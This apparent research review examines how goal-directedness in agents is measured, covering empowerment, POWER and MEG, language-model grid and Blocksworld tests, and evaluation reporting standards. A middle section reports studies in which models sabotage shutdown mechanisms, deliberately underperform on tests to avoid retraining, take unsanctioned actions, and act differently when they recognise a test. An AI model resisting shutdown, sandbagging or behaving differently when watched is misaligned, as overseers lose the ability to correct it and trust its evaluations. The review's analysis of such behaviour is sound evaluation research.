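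At the start, the agent has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment. Going left and going right both give an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. If the agent goes straight into an arm, its empowerment falls to 0 because its actions no longer affect what happens. If it visits the cue first, its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because each of its three actions now has a different, predictable result.

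Wilson and colleagues describe these values as low, intermediate and high agency, and recommend different forms of control for each. They argue that an agent with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints, while one with high empowerment has to be influenced through its preferences. Yet a single agent can move from one category to another in one step. The increase after the cue does reflect something about the agent, because it comes from what the agent has learned. But a trapped agent may want cheese as much as before, so these categories are a poor basis for deciding how to control it in its next environment.

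Empowerment values also depend on what the evaluator counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as the cheese, the shock and the cue, which makes 24 possible combinations. Left and right then always look different, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has moved. Wilson and colleagues built a simpler maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about.

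They also consider a version of empowerment limited to the actions the agent would choose. An agent that loves cheese would always visit the cue and then go to the cheese, so its empowerment in this version would be 0. Under MEG, the same consistency is evidence of goal-directedness. An evaluator who confused the two measures could therefore give the most goal-directed agent the lowest score.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) treats agency as the ability to make a difference and tests empowerment on cases where that ability is absent. In the first test, a system has only one available action. It can move and change state, but its empowerment is 0 bits whether the evaluator looks one, two or three steps ahead.

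In the second case, a schedule outside the system determines what happens, and the system's actions have no effect. Empowerment is again 0 if the evaluator models this correctly, but 1 bit if the evaluator mistakes the schedule for the system's action.

Tsiokos also measured empowerment for an agent moving around a ring. In one version of the ring, the distance the agent moves depends on when it makes the move, so the order of its moves matters. In the other version, timing makes no difference. Median empowerment measured one step ahead was 1.05 bits in both versions. Measured two steps ahead, it was 1.66 bits in the version where timing matters and 1.12 bits in the other, so a one-step test would not have detected the difference.

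In another experiment, the agent had three levels of skill, and at higher levels its moves went wrong less often. Median empowerment rose with skill, from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits. The model represents skill as a change in the transitions, so making the floor less slippery would have the same effect as making the agent more skilful. Tsiokos says these results don't establish anything about goals.

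### From positions to policies

POWER and empowerment describe a position in an environment, whereas goal-directedness scores such as MEG describe a policy. A mouse that picks arms at random at the junction has 4 bits of empowerment and a MEG of zero, while a mouse that always reaches the cheese in the corridor has 1 bit of empowerment and the highest MEG possible there.

Xu and Rivera connect the two kinds of measure. In their ten-state environments, the most useful clue for the classifiers that estimated their ratio was whether a policy stayed put. The second was how many onward states the policy's path offered, and the third was how many steps the policy took before repeating itself. Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and passed through states with more exits. Combining clues raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, which suggests that the clues overlap.

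Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that their score is related to power-seeking, as the theorems of Turner and colleagues would predict. The agreement is reassuring about the classifiers, but it isn't independent evidence that goal-directed systems seek power. The examples of goal-directed policies were optimal policies for random rewards, which are what the theorems describe. Every state in these environments also had an action for staying put, so the design of the environments partly explains why the most useful clue was available.

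Dreamland can reverse which policies have the higher ratio, because the ratio depends on how many reward functions favour a policy. Suppose an agent first chooses between shutdown and a room and, if it enters the room, picks one of three places to stay. Only the four end states have rewards, which are random and independent. Of the six policies, those that choose shutdown have a ratio of 0.5, and those that choose the room have 1.5. If thirty dream states replace shutdown, the policies that go to Dreamland have a ratio of 1.82, and those that go to the room have 0.18.

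Replacing shutdown with Dreamland also raises POWER at the position after the first choice from 0.5 to 0.97, and empowerment there from 0 to 4.9 bits. In both cases, though, an agent that always takes that option has a MEG of 0.69 nats for the goal of taking it, because a random agent would take it half the time. The number of later choices doesn't affect MEG for this goal.

Pursuing a goal can also mean giving up POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 0.75 or to one with 0.67. With independent uniform rewards and a discount factor approaching 1, moving to the lower-POWER state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The higher-POWER state keeps one more end state available, but that end state is best for only a third of reward functions, and for the rest the move is a detour. An evaluator who took every move towards less POWER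 as evidence that the agent lacked a goal would usually be wrong here.

The table shows how changes to an environment affect each measure. For MEG, the system's rate of correct choices stays the same and the evaluator records those choices. POWER and empowerment are measured at the position where the agent chooses, except in the row about end states behind one option, where they are measured at the position the agent reaches by taking that option.

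| Change to the environment | MEG | Xu–Rivera ratio | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More possible outcomes, one of them the goal | Up if the system usually succeeds | No change in a single decision | Up, towards 1 | Up, without limit |
| More copies of a useless action | Up if the system usually succeeds | Up for policies that seldom use them | No change | No change |
| Equal numbers of copies of every action | No change | No change | No change | No change |
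| More outcomes that count as success | Down, until a random system would do equally well | Doesn't apply, as the evaluator names no goal | No change | No change |
| Noise that affects all actions equally | No change in a single decision; down if success needs several correct choices | No change in the two-room example | Down | Down, more steeply |
| More end states behind one option | No change for the goal of taking that option | Up for policies that take it | Up | Up |
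| Looking more steps ahead | Up or down, depending on when the rewards come | Depends on the discount factor instead | Depends on the discount factor instead | Up or down, depending on the layout |

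## What do tests of language-model agents show?

Some researchers give a language model an explicit goal in a small artificial world and compare its behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Others look for goals that nobody gave the model, such as avoiding shutdown, and count how often it acts on them. The results of both kinds of test depend heavily on how the researchers set up the scenario.

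### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, tests how GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigates grids. The grids are 7 to 15 squares a side, with six wall densities ranging from an open room to a maze without loops. The model navigated ten random grids for each combination of size and density, ten times each. At every step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and chose to move up, down, left or right.

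The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open rooms to 66.6 per cent in mazes.

Random moves are also more often optimal in open rooms, although only one move is optimal once the model reaches the goal's row or column. For a goal four squares up and four across, a random move is optimal an average of 37.5 per cent of the time along a route that goes all the way up first, and 47 per cent along a zigzag, compared with 25 per cent in a maze without loops.

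Lucky guesses can't explain why GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in mazes than in open rooms, because it made no mistakes in open rooms. Correcting for chance makes the drop larger, because it lowers the model's accuracy in mazes from 66.6 to 55 per cent. But 66.6 per cent accuracy is much stronger evidence of a goal in a maze than in an open room. If we treat each move as a separate decision, that accuracy provides 0.38 nats of evidence per move where one move in four is right, and only 0.06 where two are.

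A model can also get a perfect score in an open room without planning a route. The prompt numbers the rows and columns, so the model would only need to compare its own coordinates with the goal's. A model that did only this might get stuck behind a wall, but an evaluator who tested only in open rooms couldn't distinguish it from one that plans.

The step limit also affects accuracy. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run after 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route needs, to filter out cases where the model was stuck moving back and forth. Suppose a model walks halfway to the goal and then alternates between two squares, so that half its remaining moves are right. Its accuracy would be 67 per cent with this limit and 58 per cent with a limit twice as long.

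Rotating or reflecting a grid doesn't change the number of optimal moves at each square, so it allows a cleaner comparison. Arghal and colleagues tried both, along with transposing the grid and swapping the start with the goal, and found no significant difference in any measure across 300 pairs of grids. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the grid's orientation.

In early trials, the model looked much less goal-directed when part of the grid was hidden. It could see only squares within three steps of where it had been, and it walked into walls, headed for known dead ends and retraced its steps needlessly. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and went to dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. An evaluator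 who had used only partly hidden grids would probably have given the same model a far lower score.

### Too few visits

When a model has visited a square only a few times, Arghal and colleagues' method of counting its moves makes its policy look more predictable than it is. The table shows the average entropy estimate, in nats, for two policies.

| Visits to the square | Picks one move 80% of the time, another 20% | Picks among four moves at random |
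|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.22 |
| True entropy | 0.50 | 1.39 |

The size of the error depends on the layout. All ten runs through a maze tend to cross the same squares, because there is only one route to the goal. In an open room, the runs can take different routes, and many squares may get only one visit. The entropy estimates would then be lowest in open rooms, which could explain part of the increase that Arghal and colleagues found at higher wall densities.

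A small number of visits can also make the model look worse in open rooms. If it picks evenly between two equally good moves, as the paper's optimal policy does, the true Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero, but the estimate after one visit is 0.22 nats. The paper still found that divergence rose with wall density, so the real rise may be steeper than reported.

### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal. It succeeded every time, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key in place. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

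The second figure is less striking than it sounds. Only 2.8 per cent of moves were non-optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up about 2 per cent of all moves. Every step in a grid also takes the model either closer to the key or further away, so perhaps half its mistakes would have been towards the key by chance. The paper doesn't give a chance rate for comparison.

When two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. This suggests a real preference for the key, but the paper doesn't report how often the model took the same route when the key was absent. The model's success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

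Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Another possible cause is the prompt, which explains how keys and doors work and includes both in its worked example. An evaluator who didn't know the goal and tried to infer it from the model's mistakes might conclude that the goal was to get keys.

### A map inside the model

A wrong move may still be a sensible step towards the goal if the model is mistaken about the grid's layout. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to decode the layout from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then worked out which moves would be optimal on the decoded layout.

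| Wall density | Moves right on the real grid (%) | Moves right on the decoded map (%) | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94.6 | None were wrong |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

On average across the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the actual grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute these failures to poor internal maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

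This figure also needs to be compared with chance. None of the wrong moves would be right on a decoded map identical to the real grid, but up to half would be right if the map were an open room unrelated to the grid. The 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls is well above both, so mistaken beliefs probably explain most errors there. The 37.4 per cent in mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, may be no better than chance.

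If the model acted on the decoded map, the map should also predict its moves better than the real grid does. On average it predicts them slightly worse, at 82.5 per cent against 86.9 per cent for the real grid. Arghal and colleagues point out that the activations locate the model and the goal only roughly, while the decoded map places each on a single square. Allowing up to ten candidate positions raised the share of moves that counted as right, but a longer list makes it easier for any move to count.

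Another experiment replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 trials, although replacing them at every layer always did. So the probe can extract a rough map from the activations, but nobody has shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

### Measuring blocks and building towers

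Everitt and colleagues try to separate ability from goal-directedness without looking inside the model. They use smaller tasks to estimate the best return that a model's capabilities allow, then rescale its actual return:

goal-directedness = (return − random return) / (best return for its capabilities − random return)

The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simple environment described in text, with three to five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. There are four tasks:

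- **Information Gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, work out how to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and Execute:** work out the two towers and build them, while 20 per cent of actions turn into random ones and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- **Combined:** do the same without being told the heights.

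To estimate what a model could achieve in Information Gathering, the researchers ask it only to find the height of one block and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights, picks the two blocks that look tallest, and records the height of the tower they make. The random return comes from stacking two blocks picked at random.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest for goal-directedness, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did well. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, taller than any block can be. It wrote that it should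 probably take more measurements, then built the towers without doing so.

To test whether a longer conversation alone made the Gemini models less accurate, the researchers led them through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain their lower accuracy on the whole task.

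The method gives credit to a model that makes full use of limited abilities, and it can lower the score of a capable one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers.

Task design still affects goal-directedness scores after conditioning on capability. The tallest pair of blocks is on average 1.25 cm taller than a random pair when there are three blocks to choose from, and 2.5 cm taller when there are five. A model that can measure perfectly but builds a tower 0.5 cm too short therefore scores 0.6 with three blocks and 0.8 with five. Everitt and colleagues average over different numbers of blocks, so their result depends on which numbers they chose.

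Prompt wording also matters. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. In the tasks with two towers, all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one.

The method also assumes that models try harder on the subtasks than on the full task. Suppose a model could always choose correctly between two options, but because of low effort it is right only 80 per cent of the time in the subtask and 70 per cent in the full task. Its measured score is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.67, although its true score is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Low effort in the subtask makes the model look less able and therefore more goal-directed.

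The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and broadly similarly when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a trait of the model. But all the tasks used the same few blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

### What counts as an action?

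A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the grid, a string of tokens makes up one move. In Blocksworld, it makes up one command, such as measuring a block, and building a tower takes several commands. An evaluator could count the token, the command or the finished tower as the action, and each choice gives a different chance floor.

Suppose a model must choose one of four moves, and a valid answer is a sequence of exactly ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If tokens are the actions, a random policy almost never produces a valid answer. A model that always gives the right move has a MEG of 115 nats. A model that formats its answer correctly but picks a move at random scores 28 nats, because it gives the right answer far more often than random text would. If the four moves are the actions, the two models score 1.39 and 0 nats. Almost all of the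 token-level score therefore reflects the ability to write a valid answer.

Everitt and colleagues define the random policy as one that picks actions uniformly at random, but their simulation picks two blocks at random and assumes the tower gets built. A model that issued random commands would often fail to build anything. If the best tower is 17 cm, a random finished tower averages 15 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm, the model scores 0.5 against random towers. It would score 0.94 against random commands that never produce a tower and so have a return of zero. Random towers are the more demanding comparison, and the more useful one here, since nearly all the models could finish a tower.

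A software agent may have an unlimited number of possible actions. A model with access to a command line, for example, can write any command, so there is no obvious uniform distribution to use as the floor. Researchers who study unrequested goals usually avoid this problem by sorting whole runs into two groups, such as "complied" and "resisted", but the result then depends on where they set the boundary between the groups.

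### Resisting shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In each trial, a model worked through simple problems and learned partway that its computer would shut down before it could finish. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and in one condition a model did so 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how clear the instruction was. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message.

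Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar scenario in which the researchers varied the wording but not the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it learned that the next request would shut down its machine. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model went straight ahead with the next request.

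| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance that it may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Told that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| No advance warning, but shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 93 per cent non-compliance rate in the first version included more than sabotage. Google DeepMind counted any action other than complying, including saving results or submitting answers early, whereas the original researchers counted only successful sabotage. The same runs could therefore produce a much lower rate of resistance under the original definition.

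In the first version, a model could avoid shutdown either to finish its task or to survive. In the last version, the task is already complete, so finishing it is no longer a reason to avoid shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in this version, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. These results are strong evidence against a survival goal that operates regardless of the task, at least in this scenario.

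One commenter objected that this misses the original concern. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning in exactly the way that worries safety researchers, even if a clear instruction can override it. This is a fair point about the danger, but it isn't evidence that the model values its own survival.

Clearer instructions haven't always stopped models from resisting shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted after being told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind tried that paper's clarified prompts in its own version of the scenario and found them less effective than its own prompts. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of Schlatter and colleagues' thirteen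 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A single resistance rate for all language models would hide most of this variation.

### Failing a test on purpose

In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya found that wording had a similar effect on deliberate underperformance. A model takes an arithmetic test and reads a file stating that if it scores above 50 per cent, its developers will not deploy it and will make it unlearn what it knows. DeepSeek R1 can answer nearly all the questions but scored 50 per cent or less in 60.5 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6 per cent. At first sight, both models seem to be protecting themselves.

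R1's reasoning suggested a different explanation. The prompt said that the developers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often concluded that the developers wanted a low score. The rates fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and zero for o3 after Gerson and Aditya revised the scenario. They conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explains the behaviour.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the revision did more than remove the misleading sentence. It also made the file longer and moved the consequences into a change log, with a note that models wouldn't see them during the test. Even a model with the goal of avoiding retraining might have paid less attention to the threat or treated it as irrelevant to itself. Removing only the misleading sentence would test the explanation better.

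### Many changes at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) independently varied twelve features of a scenario in 11 environments with 23 models, collecting 628,653 samples. They looked for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. Six of the features were strategic, in that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. These included a threat to replace the AI and a conflict between its goal and the humans' goals. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

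For each model, the researchers measured how much the strategic features improved predictions on their own and when added to the other features, then averaged the two. Strategic features accounted for about half of the explained variation, and 30 to 70 per cent in most models. AISI, the UK institute that ran the study, acknowledges in its summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that a different choice of features might have given a different split.

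The effects of single features are easier to interpret. Giving the AI a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5. That would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 14 per cent, or a rate of 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Adding irrelevant material, which makes a scenario richer, made unsanctioned behaviour more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and hardly changed it in Google's.

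Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference to whether the models took it. A system that acts to get results should stop when the action can't achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models were responding more to the story than to the consequences. They add that the scenarios often mentioned effectiveness only in passing, so the models may have missed it.

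Conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in a scenario where the AI was supposed to send an urgent email. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models were often asking the user for clarification first. This was labeled unsanctioned because the email didn't go out in time, but it is weak evidence of a hidden goal.

The study also shows how searching for a scenario can inflate a result. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they revised them until some appeared. Suppose an evaluator revises a scenario that includes a threat to the AI in the same way, then removes the threat and sees the rate of unsanctioned behaviour fall. The evaluator should expect some of that fall even if the threat has no effect, because they chose the version with the threat for its unusually high rate. Järviniemi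 and colleagues reduced this bias by testing their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. Their environments still came from a search for unsanctioned behaviour, so the absolute rates aren't reliable estimates for ordinary use.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is in a test. In terms of a Markov decision process, the evaluator has then defined the state without including everything the model observes.

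Suppose a model pursues an unrequested goal in 50 per cent of the runs it classifies as real and 2 per cent of the runs it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the evaluator will see it pursue the goal in 6.8 per cent of test runs. If a later version recognises 99 per cent, the rate will fall to 2.5 per cent, even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Recognising a test can also inflate a result. In Google DeepMind's shutdown scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance warning, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with a warning. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve what the model treated as the real challenge.

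A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. In each one, a probe of the activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's output for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks, though, so the probe may partly have detected their style.

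Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In an experiment described in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding one sentence that told models the prompt was a test of their behaviour greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which adding or removing open reasoning models' remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. Telling a model that it is in a test may have a larger effect than editing what it writes about its own suspicions.

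The newest models recognise tests often enough to undermine some of them. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them so often, according to its report, quoted in Willison (2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always express. In September 2026, the AI publication Transformer reported that the independent evaluator Apollo Research had found high test awareness in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

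## What must an evaluation report for its scores to be comparable?

Agent X picks the right action from two options 90 per cent of the time, and agent Y picks the right action from sixteen options 60 per cent of the time. Which agent looks more goal-directed depends on the scale used to score them.

| Scale | Agent X | Agent Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action accuracy | 90% | 60% | X |
| MEG (nats) | 0.37 | 1.02 | Y |
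| MEG ÷ ceiling | 0.53 | 0.37 | X |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.80 | 0.57 | X |
| Rationality parameter β, with a reward of 1 for the right action | 2.20 | 3.11 | Y |

All ten figures are correct. The scales disagree because they make different allowances for Y's fourteen extra actions.

The results also don't show which agent would do better on the same test. If Y's β stayed the same, Y would be right 96 per cent of the time with two actions, which is better than X. But if Y acts at random on a fixed share of its moves, it would be right only 79 per cent of the time. An evaluator would have to test both agents in the same environment to find out. A reader who can't run that test can still convert the published scores from one scale to another if the evaluators have described their environments.

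### What existing checklists cover

Such descriptions are often missing. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose scores differed by about ten percentage points, although both had apparently tested the same model on the same programming benchmark. The tests used different scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), one of which had since changed. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

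They then wrote a checklist with five fields: the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The scaffold and environment field includes the available tools and the rule for ending a run, which correspond to the actions and the number of decisions in an MDP. Papers score 0, 0.5 or 1 on each field. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight identified its software environment precisely enough for a reader to be sure of running the same one.

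These averages are rough because one person did all the scoring. For example, that person gave the paper on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, a zero for its scaffold, but another auditor might have marked that field as not applicable. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a paper could get full marks even if its test was badly designed.

For benchmark design, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators clear out everything left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. It also recommends including an automatic solver to show that the tasks are possible, and choosing tasks that an agent is unlikely to pass by guessing. For reporting, it recommends measures of statistical significance and comparisons with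 suitable baselines. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed met all their reporting criteria.

The airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, shows why baselines matter. It includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes these tasks if it leaves the bookings unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38 per cent of all the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. On a scale where the do-nothing agent scores 0 and a perfect agent scores 1, the GPT-4o agent scores −0.05. A random baseline probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because an agent acting at random would sometimes change a booking.

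Several 2026 papers contain shorter lists of what to report. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks evaluators to report how they reset the environment, what network access the agent had and how many trials they ran. It also asks them to report separately what the agent attempted, what it completed and what someone verified. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) asks for the exact version of the environment, full logs of observations and actions, and confidence intervals.

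*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers would state the exact model version, the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty, and the results under alternative test conditions. They would also give a human baseline or explain why they had none. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other areas.

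Official guidance is less specific about environments. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidelines for testing language models and agents. In separate advice on agents that cheat in tests, NIST suggests that each benchmark should have standard rules about what agents may do, partly to make results more comparable. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI evaluators, leaves out agent evaluations and tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which together include most tests of goal-directedness.

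None of these checklists has an item for goal-directedness scores. An evaluator could follow any of them without reporting which actions are duplicates, how often a random policy reaches the goal, or whether a score is in bits or nats.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) comes closest to providing a common scale, in its case for behavioural tendencies. Each test item is annotated with a lower and an upper limit on the scale for a given tendency, and a statistical model uses a system's responses to place the system on that same scale. Evaluators could try this with goal-directedness, but the annotations would have to account for the number of actions, the noise and anything else that affects an item's difficulty.

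### A proposed reporting form

The form below is a new proposal, not an established standard. An *episode* is one run of a test from start to finish.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The actions available at each decision, and which of them have the same effect | Extra or duplicate actions change how well a random policy does |
| The number of decisions in an episode, and what ends it | MEG is a sum over decisions, and extra time can make a goal easy to reach by chance |
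| The type and amount of noise, and whether the log contains chosen or executed actions | A slip can look like a bad choice |
| The reachable outcomes, which of them count as success, and how often a random policy succeeds | An easy goal provides little evidence |
| The goal tested, or the set of possible goals searched | Searching more goals can raise MEG but never lower it |
| The base of the logarithm and the unit | The same score is 1.44 times as large in bits as in nats |
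| The scores of a random, a scripted and an optimal policy in the same environment | These show what chance, a simple habit and perfect play would achieve |
| The number of episodes, the method of estimation and the uncertainty | Short tests inflate MEG |
| What stays the same when systems are compared | A difference in prompts, tools or time can look like a difference in goal-directedness |

Even a simple grid can contain duplicate actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model always has four moves, but walking into a wall leaves it where it was, so two of the four moves in a straight passage have no effect. A random policy there is right 25 per cent of the time if the evaluator counts four actions, and 33 per cent if the evaluator merges the two that have no effect. Either count is reasonable as long as the report states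 which one the evaluator used.

Reporting how often noise changes an agent's actions can be enough to let readers correct a score. Suppose a log of executed actions shows a mouse going the correct way on 65 per cent of its trips. If readers know that it slips on half its trips, and that a slip is equally likely to take it either way, they can work out that it chose correctly (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5 = 80 per cent of the time. Without the slip rate, they could conclude only that it chose correctly between 65 and 100 per cent of the time.

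Uncertainty in a success rate makes the score uncertain too. If agent X's 90 per cent came from 45 correct choices out of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 79 to 96 per cent, so its MEG could be from 0.17 to 0.51 nats.

Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, because the same prompt may suit one model and confuse another. NAAIMES recommends always grading answers the same way, but letting the purpose of the test determine how strictly to standardise prompts and settings. Everitt and colleagues found that changing the prompt in a goal-directedness test can also change how hard a model tries. The safest approach is probably to report two results for each model, one with a prompt shared by all models and one with the prompt that worked best for that model.

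### CliffWorld on the form

MacDermott and colleagues describe their grid world clearly, but their paper still leaves gaps on the form.

| Item | In the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent moves around a grid | The number of actions, and what happens at the edge |
| Episode length | Nothing | The number of decisions |
| Noise and logging | A 30% chance that wind pushes the agent up one square; the known-utility score uses the policy's own action probabilities | Nothing |
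| Outcomes and success | 40 squares, with one to four in the goal | How often a random policy reaches the goal |
| Goal tested | The true rewards, or a utility function represented by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units | Nothing |
| Unit | Natural logarithms in the mouse example | The base used for CliffWorld |
| Reference policies | The optimal policy's MEG; a random policy's is zero by definition | The expected reward of both, and any scripted policy |
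| Sample and estimator | No sampling error for known-utility MEG; a mean over several starting points of the network for unknown-utility MEG | The number of starting points, and what the ± figures mean |
| What stays the same | The grid and the wind | Whether both experiments used the same episode length and search settings |

The code is public, so a reader with enough time could probably fill most of these gaps. From the paper alone, it is unclear whether the scores are in nats or bits. With four actions, the optimal policy's score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions if it is in nats, but at least 19 if it is in bits.

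Reporting a scripted policy's score would also help readers interpret the rewards. In the narrower CliffWorld from the imitation library's tutorial, an expert averages 325 points over 40 steps. With MacDermott and colleagues' rewards, a script that always moves right would lose 50 points on the five cliff squares, then collect 10 points a step at the goal for the rest of the episode, for a total of roughly 290 to 300. Without this baseline, an evaluator who saw a system score 290 might think it had nearly mastered avoiding the cliff, even though a policy that ignores the cliff could score as much.

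### A minimum robustness test

Reporting the details of one environment doesn't show what would happen in another, so the form should come with a small experiment. The evaluator should start with one environment and change one feature at a time: the number of actions, the length of an episode, the noise, or the share of outcomes that count as success. The evaluator should test the system and the reference policies at three or more settings of each feature and publish every result.

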